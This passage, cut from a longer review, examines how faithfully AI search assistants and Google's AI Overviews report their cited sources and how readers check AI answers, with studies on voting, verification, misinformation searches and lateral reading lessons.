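| Failed on suitability | 8.0% | 30.1% |
| Passed both, if the faults are independent | 53.1% | 61.3% |
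| Passed both, lowest possible | 49.7% | 57.6% |
| Passed both, highest possible | 57.7% | 69.9% |

If the faults are independent, an assistant is equally likely to misreport suitable and unsuitable pages. The share of citations passing both tests is then the product of the two passing rates, which is 0.577 × 0.920 = 0.531 for GPT-5 and 0.877 × 0.699 = 0.613 for Haiku. The share is lowest if the two faults never affect the same citation and highest if they occur together as often as possible. The two models' ranges barely overlap, so on these scores Haiku has the higher share under almost any assumption. But readers who only compared Haiku's answers with the linked pages would usually be reassured, even though three in ten of those pages were an unsuitable type of source.

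Seo and colleagues argue that the faults are independent because 0.42 percent of citations failed all three tests, which matches the product of the three separate failure rates. That match does not show that any two of the faults are independent. The shares of citations that failed only one test (22.2 percent on fidelity, 19.8 percent on suitability and 2.2 percent on purpose) give a better check. They imply that about 6.6 percent failed on both fidelity and suitability, compared with the 8.3 percent that independence predicts.

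Part of this gap arises because models with more of one fault had less of the other. But if the faults were independent within each model, about 7.8 percent of citations would still have had both, so the two faults seem to coincide slightly less often than chance would predict. About 49 percent of all citations passed both tests. If GPT-5 and Haiku follow the general pattern, their true shares of citations passing both tests are a little below 53.1 and 61.3 percent.

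Choosing another model from the same company made little difference to the types of sources cited. Perplexity's reasoning and standard models, for example, had similar suitability failure rates, at 31.5 and 30.0 percent, although their fidelity failure rates were 18.0 and 34.1 percent. Seo and colleagues suggest that each company's search system largely determines which sources its models cite. They could not test this directly because the companies do not let researchers swap search systems.

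### What the AI judge could not see

The judge saw only a page's text and web address, so it classified publishers by reading vertically. Its category of official institutions includes professional associations and accredited nonprofits. The American College of Pediatricians, with its .org address and references to medical journals, could easily have scored 5 on a medical question, and so could the Home Air Council. A heart specialist's careful blog would have scored 1. The suitability rate therefore measures how often assistants cited a doubtful type of page. It misses unreliable publishers that resemble good ones, which lateral reading is best at exposing.

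The scoring table also affects comparisons between subjects. Suitability failures were more common for pages on medicine, law and finance (38.3 percent) than for other pages (21.1 percent). Some of this difference comes from the table itself, because no page about everyday life, shopping, travel or the workplace can score below 3, whoever publishes it.

Three people checked the judge's labels on 200 examples of each task. The labels matched the majority view 90.5 percent of the time on fidelity, 83.5 percent on subject and 83.0 percent on type of publisher. The examples overrepresented rare cases, so the judge may have done better on ordinary ones. A wrong label also doesn't always change whether a citation passes. Still, a fidelity error rate of around one in ten is large compared with Haiku's fidelity failure rate of 12.3 percent.

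The researchers extracted cited text differently for different companies, which makes comparisons between them less certain. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each link, which could include a claim the link wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic and Google, they used text that the companies' own systems had connected to the source. They list the Anthropic field as "cited_text," which, according to Anthropic's manual, holds a quotation from the page instead of Claude's own sentence. If the researchers treated that quotation as part of the answer, the judge was comparing the page with itself. The blood donation example doesn't settle the question, because its wording differs from the blog's by only one word. Until someone checks this, the 30-point gap in fidelity between GPT-5 and Haiku is weak evidence that Claude reports its sources more accurately.

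The researchers also could not download or read the pages behind 36.8 percent of the original citations. They failed to retrieve 68 percent of forum addresses and 55 percent of blog and social media addresses. Since many of these pages would score badly on suitability, Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds. But they also lost nearly 120,000 citations to PDFs and similar files, which often contain research papers and official reports. Leaving out those files makes the sources look worse, especially for GPT-5, which cited such files five times as often as Haiku did. The true suitability failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than 27.1 percent.

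The questions were also unusually difficult. Seo and colleagues chose communities on topics such as medicine, personal finance and car repair, where good answers need expertise and companies have something to sell. One question asked about the upper and lower limits on the price of VIX futures, contracts tied to expected stock market swings. Assistants may do better on simpler questions with many good sources, such as who won Euro 2024. Some of the models were also outdated. The GPT-5 version dated from August 2025, while Jiang and colleagues began recording GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT in March 2026.

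Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 96 percent of users encounter a flawed citation, but elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at up to 90 percent. Their results for individual models support 96 percent, but as a share of answers rather than users, because no users took part in the study. Of the answers from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast that had at least one citation they could assess, 96.1 percent had a citation that failed at least one of the three tests. Haiku had the lowest share, at 71.3 percent.

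These high percentages partly reflect how many links each answer contains. Only 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed on fidelity, but with an average of 12.7 assessed citations per answer, 63 percent of its answers had at least one such failure. An answer with one weak citation among twelve may still be correct and well supported.

A claim can be true even when its citation fails. When a user asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models gave the same answer: ordinary fish oil has very little, unlike cod liver oil. Every assessed citation from the two Claude models passed on fidelity, while at least 80 percent of those from Google's and Perplexity's models failed. Readers who trusted the answer would have reached the same conclusion with any model, but those who tried to confirm it from the links would have found this much easier with some models than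 with others.

### How AI Overviews compare with their sources

Xu and colleagues found fewer unsupported statements in Google's AI Overviews, where 11.0 percent of the claims they checked lacked consistent support. For 7.0 percent, no page they could read mentioned the claim, and for another 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it. One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In the remaining cases, the cited pages conflicted with each other, as they did over the year of *Good Grief*.

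The true rate is probably below 11 percent because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Live information also caused false alarms. Google may have reported the temperature correctly, but the cited weather page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it.

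The two studies measured support differently, so their results don't show that AI Overviews are about three times as faithful as the models in CiteTrace. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues judged each citation separately. A reader who opens one link is in much the same position as the CiteTrace judge, because that page may not support the claim even if another source cited in the Overview does.

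The higher credibility of the sites cited in Overviews disappears when the comparison includes only the top ordinary results:

| Ordinary results in the comparison | Average credibility of sites cited in Overviews (0 to 1) | Average credibility of ordinary results (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First result only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
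| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

About half of the links on the full results page led to social media and other platforms for users' own posts, compared with 14 percent of the links in Overviews. These platforms lower the page's average credibility score. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks to Overviews. Someone who would once have opened it would probably have reached a site at least as credible as those the Overview now cites, although the difference in the scores is small.

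Xu and colleagues describe the quality of an Overview's sources and its fidelity to them as largely independent, but they don't test this directly in their main results. Their averages by subject hint at a connection between credible sources and accurate reporting. The five subjects with the highest fidelity, which include health, politics and science, all had cited sites of above-average credibility. Shopping, technology, and jobs and education had some of the lowest fidelity, and their cited sites were below average in credibility. The subjects differ in many other ways, so these averages cannot show whether better sources lead to more faithful answers.

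### Cited pages that AI wrote

Readers who know a page's publisher do not always know who wrote it, or whether AI did. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified as AI-written about 16 percent of the 19,154 pages from which the researchers could extract text.

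The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini (14.7), Perplexity (9.4) and ChatGPT (7.3). ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers could not read, so the share among readable pages must be higher.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI models. It did less well on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had reported were publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all 105, Pangram missed about 31 percent of them, and the 16 percent figure would be an underestimate. The researchers could not verify its verdicts on the cited pages. They checked 200 of the pages it had flagged and found no statement about AI use. Pangram's error rate on other types of page, such as company or government sites, is also unknown.

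Allaham and Diakopoulos's findings are more useful as a warning about relying on a publisher's name than as evidence of inaccuracy, because an AI-written page can be accurate and they did not test whether these pages were. The pages flagged as AI-written included some from the Times of India and from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. A reader could reasonably trust either name without knowing whether anyone had reviewed the text. Another 28 came from Factually, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. An assistant that cites such a page sends the reader to another AI's summary instead of the original evidence.

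AI-written pages could also make corroboration less reliable, because AI can reword one claim so thoroughly that pages repeating it look like independent sources. The reader would have to trace the claim to its origin to discover that the pages share a source.

### What users seem to respond to

Audits measure the quality of citations, but not whether readers notice it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this question through people's preferences. Visitors to a public website typed in their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed search-grounded assistants side by side, and could vote for the one they liked better. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, then estimated how features of the answers related to the votes.

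| Feature of the answer | Relationship with winning votes |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +0.334 |
| More citations | +0.209 |
| Citations to technical sites, such as Stack Overflow | +0.073 |
| Citations to community sites, such as Substack | +0.061 |
| Citations to social media, such as TikTok | +0.057 |
| Citations to Wikipedia | −0.071 |
| Citations that support the claim | +0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | +0.273 |

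A positive number means answers with more of a feature tended to win, and zero means no relationship. The last two rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations, in which an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This fits the earlier experiments, in which trust fell little or not at all when researchers substituted irrelevant or broken links. It suggests that voters rarely distinguished pages that supported a claim from pages that didn't. However, answers with many citations usually contain more of both kinds, so both correlations may partly reflect the total number of citations. Models that search more widely may also write better answers for other reasons. Miroyan and colleagues describe all these relationships as correlations and do not claim that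 extra citations cause people to prefer an answer.

Votes were more strongly related to the number of citations than to the type of publisher. Even the modest differences between publishers may not reflect trust in the publishers themselves. Wikipedia, surprisingly, had a negative score. In one comparison on a sports news question, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages and had more recent information. The voter could have preferred the more recent information without considering Wikipedia's reliability. Similarly, people who ask programming questions may like answers based on Stack Overflow because the code works.

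Votes also measure trust imperfectly. A person can prefer an answer because it is longer or clearer and still doubt some of its claims. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the original voters 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, since only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

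Readers may also trust the system that selected the page. *In Google We Trust* (Pan and colleagues, 2007) reports a study that tracked students' eye movements as they used Google results, some of which the researchers had secretly reordered. The students strongly favored links near the top, even when their text was less relevant. When the order was poor, they examined the results more closely but were still less successful at finding what they needed. Their choices reflected confidence in Google's ranking as well as their own judgment of each passage.

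Featured snippets are boxes above Google's ordinary results that quote an answer from a single web page. Bink and colleagues (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, found that the boxes strongly influenced people's responses to debated topics. That influence could have come from the quoted words, the name of the site or the belief that Google had picked the best answer. These causes are even harder to separate in AI Overviews, because Google's model writes the passage and may draw on several publishers.

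### An experiment that could separate the two

None of the experiments described so far varied the passage and the publisher independently. The experiments that changed where links led did not show a recognizable publisher's name beside each version of a passage. In Search Arena, the two answers could differ in wording, length, accuracy and sources at once.

A two-by-two experiment could separate trust in a passage from trust in its publisher. Each participant would see one of two passages about humidifiers. The confident version would state that running one at night cuts colds by 40 percent. The cautious version would explain that the figure comes from a small survey of homes with very dry air. Researchers would randomly attribute each version to either a national health agency or a humidifier retailer. They would print the publisher's full name beside the passage and keep the layout the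 same. Before opening any links, participants would rate how likely it is that humidifiers prevent colds.

Suppose people who saw the agency's name rated their trust in the confident passage at an average of 5.5 out of 7 and the cautious one at 5.0. If the averages for the retailer were 5.4 and 4.9, changing the wording would matter five times as much as changing the publisher, and trust would depend mostly on the passage. If the retailer's averages were 3.5 and 3.0, the publisher would matter four times as much as the wording. The effects could also depend on each other. Confident wording might increase belief in a passage from the agency but arouse suspicion of one from the retailer.

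A small difference in trust between publishers would be hard to interpret if participants never noticed the names. The researchers should ask participants afterward who published the passage, and include another group that sees no name. They would also need to repeat the test with many claims, since people may already have firm opinions about humidifiers.

The experiment would be more useful for understanding lateral reading if it also included the Home Air Council. Most people can guess why a retailer might exaggerate the benefits of humidifiers, but they can't tell from the council's name that manufacturers fund it. If participants trusted the council almost as much as the health agency, they would be relying on trust in a source they didn't know enough about. The researchers could then let participants search the web, and record who looked up the council and whether they changed their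 ratings.

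## Who checks elsewhere, and whether checking improves accuracy

Counting citation clicks misses readers who check an AI answer by asking a search engine or another chatbot the same question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) captured such checks by logging the pages people visited while deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

### A chatbot with a search button beside it

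Yazan and colleagues analyzed data from 199 people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question page already showed an answer and links from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomly varied which questions it got wrong.

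Participants could send the chatbot messages or press a "Web Search" button, which opened Google's results for the question without an AI summary. They could also go to any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they opened.

Most participants either checked every time or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened a non-AI page for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. A non-AI page is anything other than a chatbot or an AI-written search summary. About 41 percent of participants visited another AI tool at least once, and 13 percent only read the chatbot's answers.

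Participants did hardly any of this checking through the chatbot's own links, so counting only citation clicks would miss nearly all of it. Pages the chatbot had linked to made up 1 percent of the non-AI pages visited. Participants averaged 1.7 non-AI pages per question, or roughly 2,000 across 1,194 answers, so about 20 visits went to linked pages. That is one or two visits per 100 answers, close to the rate at which people click cited links in AI Overviews.

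The experiment probably overstates how often people check in everyday life. The search button sat just below the chatbot, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. The count of non-AI pages also seems to include Google's results pages, so some recorded checks may have been a glance at a list of snippets.

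Using everyday browsing data, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people who adopted AI chatbots went on to visit a wider range of websites and increasingly used chatbots and search engines together. This is only an association, since people may start using a chatbot when they have more to look up. Visiting more sites also does not show that they checked the chatbot's answers.

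The checking that Yazan and colleagues recorded was corroboration. Their button searched for the question itself, and they sorted pages into only two groups, AI tools and everything else, so their results can't show whether anyone investigated a publisher.

### The same people check every time

Yazan and colleagues estimated what made a participant more likely to open a non-AI page. The particular question made almost no difference. Stable differences between people accounted for about 90 percent of the variation that the measured factors did not explain.

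Participants were also no more likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so they evidently couldn't tell which answers most needed checking. In written comments, 115 of them described checking only under certain conditions, and many people mentioned intuition, such as feeling that an answer sounded wrong. Some may have used other AI tools selectively, but intuition did not make their web searches any more likely to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

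Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants checked elsewhere. In the model's baseline case, a participant with average trust had about a 61 percent chance of opening a non-AI page for a given question. For someone whose trust was 1.15 points higher on a seven-point scale, the chance was about 9 percent. More trusting participants also consulted other AI tools less, but were more likely to message the chatbot that had given the answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, by contrast, people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked links more often than people who distrusted them.

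Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the experiment, but they measured it at the end. By then the chatbot had given everyone three wrong answers, and the people who checked were the most likely to have noticed. As in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking may have caused the lower trust. Measuring trust before the first question would have helped to show whether it did.

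### Whether the checkers got more answers right

Across all the questions, people who visited more AI pages answered more accurately, while the number of non-AI pages they visited made no difference. The results are less encouraging when split by whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. In the table, a positive number means that people with more of a characteristic had better odds of answering correctly, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

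| Characteristic | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pages visited | +0.53* | +0.11 | +0.20* |
| Non-AI pages visited | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Trust in chatbots | +0.54* | −0.37* | +0.06 |
| Familiarity with the topic | +0.35* | −0.45* | −0.09 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55* | +0.91* | −0.17* |
| Knowledge of AI terms | −0.15 | +0.41* | +0.14 |

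Checking matters most when the chatbot is wrong, but neither kind of page clearly helped in those cases. Visiting other AI tools was associated with accuracy when the chatbot was right, perhaps because they confirmed its answer. The difference between the AI-page figures for right and wrong answers could be due to chance, so visiting other AI tools could still help modestly when the chatbot is wrong.

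Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with other AI tools, but one of their tests weakens the case for it. Participants who generally visited more AI pages were more accurate, but they did no better on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual. The kind of person who uses several AI tools may be more accurate for reasons other than the extra pages. A second chatbot may also search the same web pages as the first and repeat its mistake.

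The finding that ordinary web pages didn't help is hard to generalize, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions for which search results are misleading. They looked for topics where sources conflict or only nearly match the question, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results. For example, Wikipedia's list of countries with exceptional biodiversity ranks Venezuela above Colombia for plants, although newer figures put Colombia ahead.

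Another question was when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Estonia created a legal basis for access in 2000, but the researchers counted France's recognition in 2009 as the correct answer. A participant could search carefully, read about Estonia, answer 2000 and be marked wrong. Searching should help more when good sources agree. People may also open more pages when they struggle with a question, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

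Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and others in which participants answered medical questions. Those who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with the AI and answered more accurately. Even so, participants with access to the AI were less accurate overall than those without it.

### Too much trust and too little

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If an assistant is usually right, more trusting people would probably give more correct answers overall but still accept more of its mistakes.

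Similarly, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. They rated the difficulty after answering, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had found by searching. In their comments, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them. One of the 19 used ChatGPT throughout the day and admitted to "kind of blindly" trusting it.

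Knowledge of AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token," was associated with better answers when the chatbot was wrong, and not with significantly worse answers when it was right. People who knew these terms did not check significantly more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found.

The chatbot's tone had a less certain effect. Some participants got a friendly version that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" This did not change how often they checked. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers. But the odds of agreeing with right answers rose almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Friendliness may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than with its mistakes in particular.

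### When searching makes false news more believable

Yazan and colleagues chose their questions to produce misleading search results, but ordinary news searches can produce them too. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants judged popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within three days of publication. The researchers classified each article by the most common verdict among professional fact checkers.

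Two of the experiments compared people who were told to search online with people who were not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

| Experiment | Change in false or misleading articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
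| 3. Same as the second, months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Before and after, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with recorded Google searches | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly judged it true changed their answer to false.

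Aslett and colleagues explain this with the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Mainstream outlets may ignore the subject, and fact checks may appear late or never. Low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, so someone who searches for the claim finds several pages that seem to confirm it but are not independent.

The fifth experiment recorded what Google returned. Among people searching about false articles, 38 percent saw at least one site that NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets, considered unreliable, compared with 15 percent of people searching about true articles. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable results were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

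This pattern fits the data-void explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned people to search or not, but people's search terms affected the quality of their results. Those who saw poor results may already have been more inclined to believe the article.

Search terms made a large difference. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine." Of the searches that included this phrase, 63 percent returned unreliable sites, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned none.

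People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline or web address into the search. These searches made up only about 9 percent of the total and roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. Better wording would therefore help some people a great deal, but it would not address most of the searches that return unreliable sites.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true news, especially from low-quality sites. In the fifth experiment, belief in true articles rose by 23 points for low-quality sites and 9 points for mainstream ones. Readers may have had little reason to trust an obscure site until they found the same story elsewhere. Corroboration can make a true claim from a weak publisher more believable, but it does the same for a false claim when other sites repeat it.

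Professional fact checkers often disagreed about which articles were false, so Aslett and colleagues repeated their analysis using only false articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact checker changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. Google's results have also changed since 2021.

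Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023). After 104 people watched videos containing misinformation and then searched the internet, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos before searching, and they may have found plenty of reliable health information. The contrast with Aslett and colleagues suggests that the value of a search depends heavily on what information is available.

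### What people learn when they stay with the answer

Relying on AI could also affect how well people judge information without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this at the MIT Media Lab in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. Over four weeks, 67 people completed three sessions in which they judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or fake. They judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

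With the chatbot's help, participants were 21 percentage points more accurate on average. But in the unaided test at the end of the last session, they were 15.3 points less accurate than in the same test four weeks earlier, almost entirely because they did worse on fake items.

The drop is measured from a test at the end of the first session, after participants had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a comparison with people's performance before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, a change that was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness within a session explains part of the larger drop.

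The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could have lowered the scores. The researchers also removed six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had less reason to question it than they would in everyday use. The tests measured how well people judged a picture and a headline, which is closer to vertical reading than to searching elsewhere.

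*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides the missing comparison for arithmetic and reading comprehension. In its experiments, people who used AI and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. This makes it more plausible that participants in the MIT study really did lose unaided skill, but solving an arithmetic problem is very different from judging news.

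AI summaries may also change how deeply people learn about a subject, even when the summaries are accurate. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

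A second experiment gave 1,979 people the same results either as a summary or as a set of linked websites. A third compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results. Across the experiments, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, more generic advice. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that readers also found this advice less helpful, although they didn't know which tool the writer had used.

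Another experiment, with about 800 people, included a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links with its answers. Only about one person in four clicked any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. People who used this version still reported shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary search. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer told Science News Explores that following the links or checking the facts would provide some of the benefits of a web search.

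These experiments show a downside of skipping the sources, but they did not test whether checking them improves accuracy. Long and original advice can still be wrong, especially if the writer took it from a poor website. The participants were also paid volunteers whose pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions and ordinary search for subjects that people want to understand well.

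### When leaving the answer helps

Checking leads readers to correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones, so its value depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose that searching leads a reader to correct half of the wrong answers and abandon 5 percent of the right ones. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, the reader corrects 15 and abandons three or four right ones. If only five are wrong, the reader corrects two or three and abandons about five, so checking every answer makes the reader slightly less accurate. Checking could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer is far more dangerous than rejecting a right one.

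People who trust the assistant and never check its answers have the most wrong answers to correct. But they may gain little if they start checking by pasting the assistant's sentence into Google, particularly on a new or obscure subject. The people most comfortable with searching may already check too much. The 82 participants who opened web pages on every question might benefit more from choosing better what to check than from searching again.

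The wording of the search also matters. For the humidifier answer, searching for "humidifier cuts winter colds by 40 percent" could return the Home Air Council's page and shops repeating its figure. Searching for "humidifiers common cold clinical trials" leaves out that figure and is more likely to find independent research. An AI assistant could help choose the terms. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) describes a hybrid approach in which students use AI to suggest search terms and then confirm the facts through a search engine.

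Lateral reading would take a different search, such as "Home Air Council funding." None of these experiments measured whether people made that kind of search or became more accurate when they did. It could help in a data void, where a reader finds the same story on five sites and needs to know whether the sites are connected. But like a search about the claim, it can fail because there is too little information, since an obscure publisher may barely be mentioned outside its own pages. A reader who finds nothing about the council still doesn't know who funds it, and has good reason to look for another source on colds.

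## Teaching and prompting people to check AI answers

Few people look up an unfamiliar publisher unless someone has taught them to. Researchers have measured how well this teaching works, but mainly on ordinary web pages. Educators disagree about how to adapt the lessons to AI answers, and some would let the AI assistant do part of the checking.

### What lessons achieved on ordinary web pages

Brodsky and colleagues tested a lateral reading curriculum in a first-year civics course at a large public university in the northeastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with the curriculum and one without it. The 136 students who received the curriculum spent six class sessions learning to research sources and claims, and had three online assignments. Another 94 took the usual civics lessons.

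Before and after the lessons, students rated their trust in four items, such as a photograph or a news article, and explained their ratings. To get full marks on an item, a student had to search elsewhere and reach a sound judgment. Before the lessons, only 7 percent of students got full marks on any item. Afterward, students who had taken the curriculum got full marks on an average of 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for those who had not.

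| Item in the final test | Full marks with the curriculum | Full marks without it |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or health article | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Message from an interested organization | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The odds of getting full marks were about 36 times higher with the curriculum. That estimate is very uncertain (the plausible range is 7 to 185) because hardly any students without the curriculum got full marks. Even with the curriculum, 39 percent of students never got full marks.

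Students did worst on the items closest to lateral reading in the narrow sense. These included a tweet about gun owners from MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, and a National Mining Association video about coal technology. Brodsky and colleagues accepted any trust rating from low to high on these items, so the poor results mostly reflect how few students searched.

The scoring also rewarded leaving the page to search, so a student who judged an item correctly without doing so could earn at most two of the four points. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that students learned to search than that their judgment improved.

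*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) studied high school students across an urban district. After training, teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. The researchers compared 271 students in these classes with 228 in regular ones. According to Edutopia, an education website, scores rose by 71 percent with the lessons and 25 percent without them. If both groups started at the same level, the students who took the lessons finished with scores about 37 percent higher.

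The 25 percent rise in the regular classes is a reason to be cautious about studies with no comparison group. *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* (Wineburg, 2025) describes 150 minutes of online lessons in a government course at Georgia State University. The scores of 3,488 students improved by 18 percent over a semester. Wineburg mentions no comparison group, so some of that gain might have happened anyway. In an earlier online college course, Breakstone and colleagues found that 3 of 87 students read laterally before the lessons and 67 did afterward. A change that large is harder to attribute to practice with the test.

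*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, including 14 on lateral reading. The lateral reading lessons improved results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But the effect varied so much between studies that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.34) to a very large positive one (1.44).

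Fendt and colleagues conclude that lateral reading lessons work better than older methods, which had average effects of 0.35 to 0.42. The difference was statistically significant only at their 10 percent threshold, not at the usual 5 percent. Across all the methods, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29), so search habits seem easier to teach than judgment.

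### Whether the gains last

CTRL-F, a Canadian school program, provides some of the few results from a test given weeks after the lessons. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took the program. The program's own page, *The Evidence*, reports that students read laterally in 11 percent of cases before the lessons and 59 percent afterward. A press release, *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*, reports no decline about six weeks later.

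Only 994 of the 2,278 students took a delayed test, and their classes may have been unusually committed. Six weeks is also a short time to test a habit that people need for life. Fendt and colleagues found few other studies with delayed tests and call for research on whether students use these skills outside class.

Asking students about their habits would not settle this. Before the college curriculum began, students told Brodsky and colleagues that they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often" for schoolwork, but almost none of them did so on the test. The tests may also overstate everyday checking, since students are told to evaluate something and know that a teacher will see the answer.

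### Researching a publisher and checking a claim

In a 2026 classroom study, *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration*, McGrew and Reynolds listened to students discuss how they had researched sources and checked claims. The students' teachers had introduced both activities as "lateral reading," but McGrew and Reynolds found that the two involve different reasoning and recommend teaching them separately.

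For example, to judge the Home Air Council in the humidifier answer, a student has to understand why a manufacturer's money might matter, but judging the claim about colds requires comparing studies and noticing whether several pages rely on the same one. A student could do one well and the other badly. McGrew and Reynolds analyzed discussions, so their study does not show how much separate lessons would improve students' judgments.

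### Lessons that apply lateral reading to chatbots

Mike Caulfield introduced his four-step SIFT routine in 2017. The letters stand for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. To investigate a website, for example, students search for its address followed by the word "wikipedia." Caulfield argues that most students can recognize a good source once they know something about it, and that they struggle mainly because they don't gather that information.

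Caulfield recalls in *SIFT for AI* that for a long time, when people asked him for an AI version of SIFT, he replied that SIFT already worked for AI. The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford fact-checker research, takes a similar approach in *AI Chatbot Claims*, in which students learn how chatbots produce information and then use lateral reading to investigate what a chatbot has told them. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a similar 60-minute lesson for CRAFT, a Stanford collection of classroom materials about AI. The lesson also covers how to prompt an assistant for better information.

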